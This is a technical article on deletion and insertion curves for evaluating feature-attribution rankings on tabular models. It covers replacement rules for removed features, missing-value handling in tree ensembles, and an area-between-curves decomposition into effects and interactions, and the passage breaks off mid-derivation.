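# Deletion curves for tabular models: testing feature-importance rankings when inputs cannot be left out

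## What is a deletion curve?

A deletion curve is a plot used to test explanations of machine-learning models. Many explanation methods rank a model's inputs, or features, by how much each one mattered to a single prediction. To test such a ranking, one removes the features in order, most important first, and plots the model's output after each removal. The output should change a great deal in the first few steps if the ranking is good, and hardly at all if it is poor.

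Researchers developed the test for image classifiers between 2015 and 2018 and later applied it to tabular models. Most of these models need a value in every column, so removing a feature from a row means replacing its value with another. Much of the argument about deletion curves on tabular data concerns this substitution.

### Predictions, attributions and rankings

A tabular model is a function $f$ that takes one row of a table, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and returns a number $f(x)$, the prediction. Each $x_i$ is the value of one feature. The model might predict the probability that a loan applicant repays or the price a house will sell for. In practice, $f$ is often a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, and nobody can tell just by inspecting its inner workings why a particular applicant got a prediction of 0.80.

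An attribution is a number representing one feature's contribution to one prediction. The review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a prediction's attributions as a vector with one entry per feature. An entry is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. Sorting the entries ranks the features, and a deletion curve tests only this ranking. Two methods that rank the features in the same order get the same curve, even if one gives the top feature 0.40 and the other gives it 0.21.

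Attributions of this kind are local, meaning that they concern one prediction. Global importance describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset and yields one ranking for all rows. The two can differ greatly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) illustrate this with bicycles in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Wheels and handlebars distinguish bicycles in general, but if something hides them in a particular photograph, the classifier must have relied on something else, perhaps the rider. In a table, income could be the most important column across ten thousand applicants and still be irrelevant for one whose missed payments determined the prediction.

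Many attributions for tabular models rest on the Shapley value, an idea from cooperative game theory about how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders in which features can be added. Take a model with two features, A and B, whose output is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.80 with both. Added first, A raises the output by 0.20; added second, by 0.60; its Shapley value is therefore 0.40. For B the two effects are 0.10 and 0.50, which average 0.30, and the two values together make up the full rise of 0.70. In general, if $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

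$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method called SHAP on this formula. They took $v(S)$ to be the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$, because most models cannot accept rows with arbitrary gaps. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so SHAP software usually estimates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

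Two other methods appear often in the literature. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the complicated model's outputs near one input and uses the simple model's coefficients as attributions. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), works on neural networks. It adds up the gradient of the output with respect to each feature along a straight line from a reference input to the input being explained.

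### Faithfulness, and why the test is indirect

These methods often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Someone with two conflicting rankings of the same applicant's features would want to know which to believe.

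The property at issue is faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called for distinguishing faithfulness from other desirable properties of an explanation. They also argued that it should be treated as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard is unrealistic. Faithfulness is most often confused with plausibility, which is whether an explanation looks right to people.

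Researchers can calculate the correct attributions for a simple linear model from its coefficients, once they have chosen what to compare each value with. They can also build artificial tasks in which they know what the model must have used. Outside such cases, there is generally no known correct explanation to compare against (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*), so any measure of faithfulness has to use a proxy.

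Human judgement is a poor test of whether an explanation describes a model correctly. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels a photograph "car" partly because it shows a road. An explanation that highlights the road is correct about the classifier, but it scores lower when compared with an annotator's box around the car. Similarly, a loan officer may be right that postcode should not be the most important factor in lending, but the model may still rely on it most.

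So testers check a ranking indirectly. If the output depends heavily on a feature, changing that feature should change the output, and anyone who can run the model can check whether it does.

### The procedure

The tester needs the model $f$, a row $x$ with $n$ features, an attribution for each feature, and a replacement value for each feature. In the simplest version, all replacement values come from one other row, the reference row $x'$.

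1. Record the original prediction, $f(x)$.
2. Rank the features by attribution, largest first.
3. Overwrite the top feature with its replacement value, run the model on the altered row, and record the output.
4. Leave that feature overwritten, overwrite the next one, and record the output again.
5. Continue until no original value remains. The row is now $x'$ and the output is $f(x')$.
6. Plot the $n+1$ outputs against the fraction of features replaced, from 0 to 1.

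The model stays the same throughout, with no retraining. The rows between the first and the last are hybrids of $x$ and $x'$, and may well be unlike anything in the training data.

To get a single score, testers take the area under the curve. With the outputs written $y_0, y_1, \dots, y_n$ and straight lines drawn between them, it is

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{y_{k-1} + y_k}{2}.$$

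When the features make the original prediction high, a good ranking causes the curve to drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

An insertion curve starts from the fully replaced row and restores the real values one at a time, again with the most important first. The output should rise early, and a larger area under the curve is better. In its catalogue of tests for explanations, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, treats inserting features in one order as equivalent to deleting them in the opposite order, because the model receives the same rows in reverse. This holds as long as both curves use the same replacement values, which they do not always do.

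Step 2 requires a choice about how to rank features with negative attributions. If a feature lowered the prediction by 0.10, removing it raises the output. Ranking by signed value puts that feature last, while ranking by absolute size might put it third and leave a bump in the middle of the curve. Scores computed under different conventions are not comparable, but Madsen and colleagues, writing about language models, complain that most of the literature does not separate the two and that readers can often tell which one a paper used only from its code.

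Finally, the procedure needs a control. Every deletion curve for a given row and reference row begins at $f(x)$ and ends at $f(x')$, whatever the ranking. A fall from 0.80 to 0.10 therefore doesn't show that the ranking is good, since a random ranking would produce the same fall. Testers remove the features in many random orders and compare the ranking's curve with the average of the random ones. Madsen and colleagues make this comparison a strict criterion, counting an explanation as faithful if and only if masking what it marks as important hurts the model's performance more than masking at random.

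### A loan application

Suppose a bank's model predicts a 0.80 probability that an applicant will repay, based on four features: missed payments, income, existing debt and years in the current job. Replacing all four with values from a reference row lowers the prediction to 0.10. Suppose also that the effects are additive, meaning that replacing a feature lowers the prediction by the same amount regardless of which others have been replaced. The amounts are 0.40 for missed payments, 0.20 for income, 0.08 for debt and 0.02 for years in the job. These are also the Shapley values relative to that reference row, because they don't depend on the order in which the features are replaced.

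| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | All four | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect first | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.2925 |
| Smallest effect first | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.6075 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The area under the curve for the best order is the sum of four strips, each a quarter wide, with average heights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.11. The insertion curve for the same ranking goes 0.10, 0.50, 0.70, 0.78, 0.80 and has an area of 0.6075. The worst deletion order has the same area because its curve is this insertion curve read backwards.

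The average curve over random deletion orders is a straight line from 0.80 to 0.10. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) prove in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that the average is a straight line for every additive model, and that sorting the features by Shapley value then gives the best attainable area. Neither result holds in general when features interact.

Some ranking mistakes increase the area more than others. Swapping missed payments and income raises it from 0.2925 to 0.3425, while swapping debt and years in the job raises it only to 0.3075. In this example, wrongly swapping two neighbouring features always adds a quarter of the difference between their effects, so a method can misorder the minor features with little increase in the area.

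Beating the random control's average is also weak evidence here. An area of 0.3825 is better than the average of 0.45, but eight of the 24 possible orders score 0.3825 or lower, so a random order would do at least that well a third of the time. With only a few features and one row, the spread of the random scores matters as much as their average.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

Papers plot two different quantities on the vertical axis. In the loan example, it is the model's output for one applicant. Averaging such curves over many applicants still measures how far the output moves. Other papers remove the top-ranked features from every row of a test set and plot the model's accuracy. *TimeREISE* (2022), a paper on explaining time-series models, computes its deletion and insertion areas from classification accuracy and starts its insertion curves from a sample of all mean values. Madsen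 and colleagues also plot performance over a dataset.

Accuracy curves and prediction curves are easy to confuse because the plots look alike. Accuracy changes only when a predicted class flips. If the bank approves applicants at 0.50 and above, removing missed payments first, as the best order does, flips the loan decision, and the output stays below the threshold from then on. All six orders that begin with missed payments therefore have the same accuracy curve, though their areas on the prediction curve range from 0.2925 to 0.3825. Accuracy also depends on the true labels. If this applicant in fact defaulted, the prediction of 0.80 was an error, and removing missed payments corrects it. Accuracy then rises, so the ranking appears to have failed even though it correctly identified the feature behind the prediction.

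A prediction curve needs no labels and directly tests which inputs the output depends on. An accuracy curve also reflects whether the model was right. The prediction curve is therefore the relevant one for checking the explanation of a single decision.

### From pixels to columns

The deletion curve developed from an earlier test that Bach and colleagues described in 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They used it to check a new attribution method for images on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They scaled the pixels to run from −1 for white to 1 for black and "flipped" a pixel by multiplying it by −1. The average prediction for the correct digit fell much faster when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first than when they flipped pixels with scores near zero. They also plotted random flips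 for comparison. Some of the important pixels were blank. For instance, filling in the gaps on the left side of a three turned it into an eight.

Flipping works on digits because nearly every pixel is close to black or white and so has an obvious opposite. Bach and colleagues noted that photographs would be harder, since a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

Samek and colleagues applied the method to colour photographs the same year and called it region perturbation. They divided each image into squares of nine by nine pixels and overwrote the squares with uniformly random values, most relevant first, until they had replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three datasets, repeating the process ten times to reduce the effect of the random values. Their score is the average drop below the original output, taken over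 all steps and all images, so a higher score is better. On the loan example it would be 0.476 for the best order and 0.224 for the reverse. They also compared every method with random orderings, and on one of the three datasets a method based on plain gradients scored worse than random.

Petsiuk and colleagues gave the test its present form in 2018. They plotted the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed, took the area under the curve, and added a corresponding insertion curve. They replaced missing pixels differently in the two tests. For deletion, they painted regions a constant grey, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can mistake an oval patch of real pixels on a plain background for a balloon. They noted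 that starting from a blur gave every method a higher insertion score. They applied the same rules to every method, which keeps the comparison fair, but their deletion and insertion curves are not mirror images.

Most of this method also applies to tables. The ranked order, the stepwise replacement, the area and the random control work the same way on a row of four columns as on an image of fifty thousand pixels. With four columns, one can even run all 24 possible orders.

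Tables have no standard blank value. In images, grey is a recognisable convention for "nothing here", though an imperfect one, as the koala shows. Zero does not work in general for tables. Hama and colleagues cite the example of blood sugar from Sturmfels and colleagues, where zero would be a bad reference value. Averages are a problem for binary columns, which make up 36 of the 38 features in the Bangalore housing dataset, one of two that Hama and colleagues use. An average of 0.3 in a column that records whether a house has a lift would not describe any real house.

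The start and end values of the curve also differ between classification and regression. An image classifier that is sure of its answer starts near 1, and its probability for that class should be close to 0 once the whole picture is grey. For regression models, such as one that predicts house prices, Hama and colleagues point out that neither end need be near zero, that the prediction can go up and down along the way, and that the reference row may be a real observation rather than a blank. The original and reference rows can even have nearly the same prediction, in which case there is no overall fall that a good ranking could make happen earlier.

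The loan example avoided these problems by using a reference row of unspecified origin. If that row had belonged to someone with the applicant's income, replacing income would not have changed the model's output. The best ranking would then have produced the curve 0.80, 0.40, 0.40, 0.32, 0.30, and ranking income second would have looked like a mistake.

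## How is a feature removed when the model needs every input?

A trained model computes its output from a complete row. For example, a linear model that scores an applicant as 2 + 3 × income − 5 × debt ratio can't produce a score without a debt ratio. Dropping the last term gives the same score as a debt ratio of zero, the best an applicant could have. Decision trees have the same problem, because a node that splits rows on whether the debt ratio exceeds 0.4 can't assign a row without one to either branch.

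In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 explanation methods that depend on removing features and found 14 ways of removing them. Anyone who draws a deletion curve also has to choose a way to remove features.

### Missing-value branches in tree models

The main software libraries for gradient-boosted trees, which are ensembles built by adding one small tree after another, accept rows with blanks. A tester can therefore blank out the top-ranked feature and still get an output, but the meaning of that output depends on how blanks arose in the training data.

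*XGBoost* (2016), the paper behind one of these libraries, describes the mechanism. Every node has a default direction, the branch taken by rows that lack the feature. During training, the algorithm tries the candidate thresholds with all these rows on the right, then with all of them on the left, and keeps the split and direction that improve the fit most. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the software learns these directions in training.

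Suppose that applicants with heavy debts tended to leave the debt field blank. Training will then send blanks down the same branch as heavy debts. If a tester blanks the field for an applicant with modest debts, the model treats her as a heavy debtor. The curve then records the effect of leaving the field blank on a form rather than the effect of not knowing her debts. In *Explaining by Removing*, an extended version of their paper, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) state that the pattern of blanks in training must be independent of both the features and the outcome, a condition that fails here. A modeller can meet it by inserting blanks at random, but ordinary missing data rarely meet it.

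If the column had no missing values in training, the software uses a default. scikit-learn's *HistGradientBoostingClassifier* sends missing values to whichever branch received more training rows. H2O follows the same rule, according to its *Missing Values* documentation. The XGBoost FAQ does not cover this case. XGBoost's published algorithm tries sending the missing rows down each branch, but the two trials tie when there are no such rows, so the direction depends on how the code breaks ties.

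Majority routing in effect replaces the missing value, but the replacement can differ from tree to tree because each node follows the majority of the rows that reached it. Suppose most applicants have low debts but most low-income applicants have high debts. A tree that splits on debt first sends a missing debt value to the low-debt side. A tree that splits on income first, then debt, sends a low-income applicant's missing value to the high-debt side. The ensemble adds both outputs, so it treats the same applicant as having both low and high debts.

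The storage format can also change the result. XGBoost's tree models treat an unrecorded entry in a sparse matrix (a format that stores only non-zero values) as missing, but treat a zero in an ordinary table as a real value. Replacing features with zeros can therefore produce different curves for the same model, depending on the format. LightGBM's *Advanced Topics* describes a setting that makes zeros count as missing in every format.

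### The partial-input prediction

Let $S$ be the set of features kept, $x_S$ their values and $\bar S$ the set of features removed. Covert and colleagues write $F(x_S)$ for the output assigned to the partial row. They require that $F$ equal $f$ when no feature is missing, and that it not depend on the removed values. That is, two rows that agree on $S$ must get the same $F$, however much they differ elsewhere. If $S_k$ contains every feature except the $k$ ranked highest, the points of the deletion curve are

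$$y_k = F(x_{S_k}), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, n.$$

The last point, with nothing kept, is the same for every row a tester might explain.

Several procedures in use break the requirement that removed values have no influence. Blurring an image leaves traces of the original. On tables, LIME replaces a category with a random draw from the other categories, so the replacement depends on the original category. In *BASED-XAI*, a study of deletion tests on tabular data, Hameed, Sharpe and colleagues (2022) include a "max distance" rule that substitutes the value furthest from the original, so this replacement also depends on the removed value. They chose the rule as an extreme contrast to their others.

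### The replacement rules

Covert and colleagues catalogued these rules as parts of attribution methods. A deletion test also needs an $F$, which can differ from the one that produced the attributions. Hameed and colleagues vary the two separately to distinguish their effects.

The cheapest rules fill each gap with a fixed value:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S}),$$

where $r$ is a row of default values. It may hold zeros, column means, medians or, for categories, the mode (the most common value). Each step costs one run of the model. What zero means depends on how the modeller prepared the data. If the columns have been rescaled to average zero, replacing with zero is the same as replacing with the mean. Hameed and colleagues use the median and consider it more meaningful than zero for tables.

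Replacing features with values from a reference row uses the same formula and takes the same compute, with $r$ set to a real row $x'$. The replacement values are consistent with each other because they came from one person, but they may not be consistent with the values kept.

Other rules draw replacement values at random, run the model on each draw and average the outputs. With $m$ draws $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(m)}$, the estimate is

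$$F(x_S) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S, z^{(j)}_{\bar S}\bigr),$$

and each step costs $m$ runs. The rules differ in where the draws come from.

The tester can draw each column independently, taking an existing debt from one applicant and years in the job from another. This ignores every relationship between columns, including those among the replaced values. Marginal sampling instead draws whole rows and copies all the removed values from the same row:

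$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(X_{\bar S})}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the data and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. Marginal sampling preserves the relationships among the removed values but not their relationships to the kept ones. When only one feature is removed, it is the same as drawing each removed feature independently. Covert and colleagues report that marginal sampling is the default in the SHAP software. Researchers disagree about whether the hybrid rows it creates are acceptable.

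Conditional sampling respects the kept values too:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

To remove the debt ratio of an applicant with a low income and two missed payments, the tester averages the model's output over the debt ratios of people with the same income and payment record. In a table with a few yes-or-no columns, the tester can find these people by filtering for matching rows. With continuous columns, there may be no exact match for any applicant, so the tester has to estimate the distribution with a second model. The distribution also changes with each removal, and applicants with different feature rankings need different sequences of distributions.

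Finally, path weighting, from the TreeSHAP algorithm, works inside the trees. When a tree splits on a kept feature, the row follows the usual branch. When it splits on a removed feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training rows that went that way. If $n_L$ and $n_R$ rows went left and right at such a node, its value is

$$g = \frac{n_L}{n_L+n_R}\,g_L + \frac{n_R}{n_L+n_R}\,g_R,$$

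where $g_L$ and $g_R$ are the values of the two branches. The output is the sum of the root values over all trees. This takes one pass through each tree and needs no draws, but it works only for tree models and requires access to their structure. In SHAP's tree explainer, the default setting applies path weighting if the user supplies no background data and marginal sampling if the user does. Two analysts can therefore call the same function on the same model and remove features in different ways.

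### Averaging inputs and averaging outputs

Replacing a feature with its mean can give a different result from averaging the model's output over the feature's values. Suppose a model predicts the probability of default from the debt ratio alone, and outputs 0.9 if the ratio exceeds 0.4 and 0.1 otherwise. In the data, 80% of applicants have a ratio of 0.2 and 20% have 0.7. The mean ratio is 0.3, so replacing the ratio with its mean gives an output of 0.1, while averaging the outputs over all applicants gives 0.26.

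The mean ratio is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.3, which is below the threshold, so mean replacement gives a prediction of 0.1. Replacing the ratio with its median or mode, both 0.2, or with zero also gives 0.1. Averaging the model's output over draws from the ratio's marginal distribution gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, the average prediction for the bank's applicants. A single draw gives 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2.

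For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.7, whose prediction is 0.9, removing the ratio lowers the output by 0.80 under mean replacement and by 0.64 under averaging. A single draw lowers it by 0.80 or not at all. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.2, mean replacement leaves the output at 0.1, as if the ratio were irrelevant. Averaging raises the output by 0.16, because her low debt ratio had kept her prediction below average.

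No applicant in the data has a ratio of 0.3, so the data don't constrain the model's output there. If the threshold were 0.25 instead of 0.4, the model would make the same prediction for every real applicant and the average over draws would still be 0.26, but mean replacement would give 0.9 instead of 0.1.

Averages also depend on the scale of the output. Many classifiers work internally in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. On that scale, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 become −2.20 and +2.20. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their average is −1.32, which converts back to a probability of 0.21, while averaging the probabilities directly gives 0.26. SHAP's tree explainer computes attributions for XGBoost classifiers in log-odds by default, so a tester who plots probabilities is evaluating the ranking on a different scale from the one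 used to compute it.

### Which distribution does each rule assume?

Covert and colleagues also examined whether each rule makes sense as a statement about probabilities. In *Explaining by Removing*, they call $F$ consistent with a distribution $q$ if its outputs obey two basic laws of probability when the data follow $q$. One law says that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, and the other is Bayes' rule for conditional probabilities. They prove that, for a model that estimates class probabilities or an expected value, exactly one $F$ is consistent with a given $q$:

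$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q(X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S)}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

$F$ must average the model's output over the rows in $q$ that share the kept values. Given a replacement rule, we can then look for a population in which that rule gives the correct average.

| Replacement rule | Cost of each step | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, mean, median or mode | One model run | A population in which every row equals the default row |
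| Reference row | One model run | A population in which every row equals the reference row |
| Columns drawn independently | $m$ model runs | A population with the real columns but no relationships between them |
| Whole rows drawn (marginal sampling) | $m$ model runs | The real data, if the features are independent |
| Conditional sampling | $m$ model runs, plus estimating the distribution | The real data |
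| Path weighting | One pass through the trees | No distribution |

Uniform draws across each column's range, which one early attribution method used, are consistent with a population spread evenly over those ranges.

Covert and colleagues point out that consistency does not make the predictions correct. A constant rule, for example, is consistent because it assumes that everyone is identical. Marginal sampling uses more realistic values than independent draws, but it is less consistent when features are related. It averages over the real data, including the relationships between features, when every feature is removed, but it ignores the relationships between removed and kept features when only some are removed, so no single population fits both cases.

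It is easiest to see why path weighting fails with a second feature. Suppose the model now outputs 0.9 only for applicants with both a low income and a debt ratio above 0.4, and 0.1 for everyone else. As before, 20 of the 100 applicants have a debt ratio of 0.7 and the rest have 0.2. Of the 25 applicants with low incomes, 15 have the high ratio. Now suppose we remove the debt ratio of a low-income applicant.

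If the tree splits on debt first, 20 of the 100 rows went down the high-debt branch, so path weighting gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the tree splits on income first, the applicant goes to the low-income branch, where 15 of the 25 rows had high debts, so path weighting gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The two trees compute the same function and differ only in the order of their splits, but the first result matches marginal sampling and the second matches conditional sampling. A large ensemble mixes many such orders.

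The same example illustrates when the mean is a good substitute for the conditional average. Covert and colleagues, following Lundberg and Lee, set out the argument as two approximations:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{p(X_{\bar S})}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \;\approx\; f(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]).$$

Replacing the conditional average with the marginal average assumes that the features are independent. Replacing the marginal average with the model's output at the mean input also assumes that the model is linear, because only then does the average input give the average output. For the low-income applicant, the three expressions give 0.58, 0.26 and 0.1. The drop from 0.58 to 0.26 comes from ignoring the link between income and debt, and the drop from 0.26 to 0.1 comes from ignoring the threshold.

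Covert and colleagues say that the two assumptions rarely both hold, particularly for the complex models that people most want to explain. Mean replacement can still serve as a comparison with a stated default row, but it is a poor estimate of what the model would predict without knowing the feature.

### How many draws, and which ones

In the one-feature example, a single draw has a standard deviation of 0.32. Averaging $m$ independent draws divides this by $\sqrt{m}$, so the error is typically about 0.10 with ten draws, 0.03 with a hundred and 0.01 with a thousand. SHAP's developers recommend 100 to 1,000 background rows for computing attributions by marginal sampling. Deletion curves use the same kind of average, so that range is a reasonable starting point for them too.

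Testing one ranking method on 1,000 applicants with 20 features and 100 draws takes two million model runs, and each further method or random control takes two million more. Testers who need only the average curve over many rows can use fewer draws per row, because the errors partly cancel across rows. Hameed and colleagues ran three trials per experiment and measured performance over whole datasets. Three draws would be far too few to judge the explanation of one applicant's prediction. The 50 rows they sampled are the explainer's baseline, not draws in the test.

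It also matters whether the tester redraws the replacement values at each step, because redrawing can change the output even when the newly removed feature has no effect. Suppose the debt ratio is removed first and replaced with 0.2, and the next feature removed is one the model ignores. If the tester redraws all the removed values at this step, the debt ratio may become 0.7, which moves the output from 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 100 fresh draws at each step reduces this noise, but the difference between two neighbouring points still has a standard deviation of about 0.045. If the tester keeps the same draws along the whole curve, removing an ignored feature does not change the output.

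In each trial, the algorithm in *BASED-XAI* draws a replacement value for every feature of every row and uses those values throughout. With marginal sampling, each drawn row acts as a reference row with its own deletion curve. The final curve is the average of those curves, and the area under it is the average of their areas. The tester should also use the same draws for every ranking under comparison, including the random ones, so that no ranking benefits from lucky replacements.

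Conditional sampling does not allow the same reuse, because removing another feature changes the distribution of the removed values. The main way to reduce noise is then to take more draws.

### Categories and whole numbers

Many models cannot take a category such as "self-employed" directly, so modellers often use one-hot encoding. A column with three employment types becomes three columns of zeros and ones, with a single 1 marking the type that applies. If a tester treats these as three separate features, removing one can produce an applicant with two employment types or none.

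Replacing each column with its own default value has the same defect. Suppose 45% of applicants are employees, 35% are self-employed and 20% are retired. Mean replacement puts fractions in the three binary columns. The medians are all zero because no category covers more than half the applicants, so median replacement produces an applicant with no employment status.

Hameed and colleagues treat the original category as one feature. They add up the attributions of its one-hot columns, rank the total and replace all the columns at once with the encoding of a valid category. In place of the median, they use the most common category, which is "employee" in this example. In one example they show, this made the curves smoother. Grouping the columns also reduces the number of steps on the horizontal axis. The German credit dataset in their study has seven numerical and 13 categorical features, and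 the categorical ones become 54 one-hot columns, so the curve has 20 steps instead of 61.

Adding up the attributions is common, and Alibi, a software library for explanations, can do it for SHAP values. The sum may differ from the Shapley value the category would have received if it had been treated as a single feature from the start, because the two calculations can divide interactions differently. Computing the attribution for the whole group, when feasible, avoids this discrepancy.

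Marginal sampling and reference rows keep categories valid if the tester copies all of a categorical feature's columns together. They also keep counts as whole numbers, whereas a mean can give impossible values such as 1.8 dependants or 0.4 missed payments. A median can also fall halfway between two whole numbers when the number of rows is even, but the tester can use an observed value near the median instead.

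Categories stored as numeric codes need the most care. If 1 stands for renting, 2 for owning and 3 for living with family, averaging a renter with someone who lives with family yields an owner. Using an invented code for "removed" is no safer. For example, scikit-learn's gradient-boosted trees treat negative codes in a categorical column as missing values, so replacing a category with −1 sends the row down the missing-value branch.

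## Which rankings does the area under the curve reward?

Once a tester has fixed a replacement rule, each set of kept features gives one model output, and the area under the curve depends only on the order in which features are removed. In the loan example, the best order was that of the Shapley values, but the effects there were additive. Hama and colleagues adapted this measure to regression models and worked out what it measures when features interact.

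### A straight line instead of the axis

Measuring the area down to zero makes sense for an image classifier's curve, but not for a curve of predicted house prices, which may end well above zero. Suppose a model predicts 300 (in thousands of dollars) for one house, and 280 after all its values are replaced with those from the reference row. If every replacement lowers the predicted price, the area lies between 280 and 300 however the features are ranked. For a second house, whose predicted price falls from 900 to 500 in the same way, the area lies between 500 and 900. The average of the two areas therefore depends mostly on which houses the tester picked.

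Hama and colleagues therefore measure the curve from the straight line that joins its two ends. Write $\tilde x^{(j)}$ for the row after $j$ replacements, so that $\tilde x^{(0)}$ is the explained row $x$ and $\tilde x^{(n)}$ is the reference row $x'$. Their two quantities are

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{j=0}^{n} f(\tilde x^{(j)}), \qquad \text{ABC} = \text{AUC} - \frac{n+1}{2}\bigl(f(x)+f(x')\bigr).$$

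ABC stands for "area between the curves", and it is signed, so stretches of the curve above the line add to it and stretches below subtract. For deletion, where a low curve is good, the sign is reversed so that a larger ABC is better in both tests. Dividing by $n$ converts the result to the 0-to-1 axis of the loan example. In that example, the outputs for the best deletion order sum to 1.62, against 2.25 for the line. Its ABC is therefore 0.63, or 0.1575 per feature, which is the gap between the areas of 0.45 and 0.2925 found earlier.

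The line is the same for every ranking, so subtracting it never changes which ranking scores best on a given pair of rows. The subtraction keeps expensive houses from dominating an average just because their prices are high, but they can still dominate it if their features have larger effects.

Both of their tests start at the explained row and end at the reference row. The insertion test first replaces the features expected to raise the output most, and the deletion test first replaces those expected to lower it most. The deletion order is therefore the reverse of the insertion order, so one signed ranking gives both curves. The usual insertion test, which restores the most helpful real values first, passes through the same rows as their insertion test in reverse and so has the same area.

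The convention also works when the two rows have the same prediction. Suppose the model values both houses at 200, and replacing one feature adds 30 while replacing the other subtracts 30. The correct insertion order gives predictions of 200, 230 and 200, with an ABC of 30, while the wrong order gives 200, 170 and 200, with an ABC of −30. Hama and colleagues considered choosing the test by whether the output rises or falls overall, but that rule doesn't select a test when the predictions are equal, and a tiny difference between them would decide which test is used.

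### Splitting the curve into effects and interactions

To see what raises the AUC, Hama and colleagues split the change from $x$ to $x'$ into one piece for every set of features. They call this an anchored decomposition, because it measures everything from a fixed starting row. The piece for a set $u$ is

$$\Delta_u = \sum_{v \subseteq u} (-1)^{|u|-|v|}\, f(x'_v, x_{-v}),$$

where $(x'_v, x_{-v})$ is the hybrid row with reference values for the features in $v$ and original values for the rest. For the empty set, $\Delta_\varnothing$ is the original prediction. For one feature, $\Delta_j$ is the change from replacing that feature alone. For a pair it is the interaction, meaning whatever replacing both does beyond the sum of the two separate changes:

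$$\Delta_{12} = f(\text{both replaced}) - f(\text{only 1}) - f(\text{only 2}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

For example, the two-feature model used earlier to introduce the Shapley value had an output of 0.80 with both A and B present, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.10 with neither. Replacing A leaves B alone, so $\Delta_A = 0.20 - 0.80 = -0.60$. Similarly, $\Delta_B = -0.50$. The interaction is $0.10 - 0.20 - 0.30 + 0.80 = +0.40$. It is positive because replacing either feature lowers the output less when the other has already been replaced.

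The output at any point on the curve is the sum of the pieces whose features the tester has already replaced. An interaction therefore has no effect on the curve until its last member changes, and from then on it counts in full. If $\text{last}(u)$ is the position of that member in the order, the piece appears in $n - \text{last}(u) + 1$ of the points, and so

$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{u} \bigl(n - \text{last}(u) + 1\bigr)\,\Delta_u,$$

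with $\text{last}(\varnothing) = 0$. Replacing A and then B gives outputs of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.10, which sum to 1.10. The formula gives $3(0.80) + 2(-0.60) + 1(-0.50) + 1(0.40) = 1.10$ as well.

A large insertion AUC depends on interactions between features as well as their individual effects. All the members of a positive interaction should come early, and at least one member of a negative interaction should come late. A feature with a modest individual effect can therefore belong in second place if it has a strong positive interaction with the first. A strong feature can belong last because it duplicates one already replaced.

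This algebra requires only one output for each set of features, not a distribution over the data, so it also applies to curves that average over many reference rows.

### What a random order scores

In an additive model, the prediction is the starting prediction plus a separate contribution from each feature. When the ranking is shuffled, each feature's average position is $(n+1)/2$, the middle of the order, so its contributions above and below the line cancel on average and the expected ABC is zero.

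Interactions take effect later than that. The last of $k$ shuffled features lands on average at position $k(n+1)/(k+1)$, which for a pair is two thirds of the way along instead of half. Substituting this into the AUC formula gives

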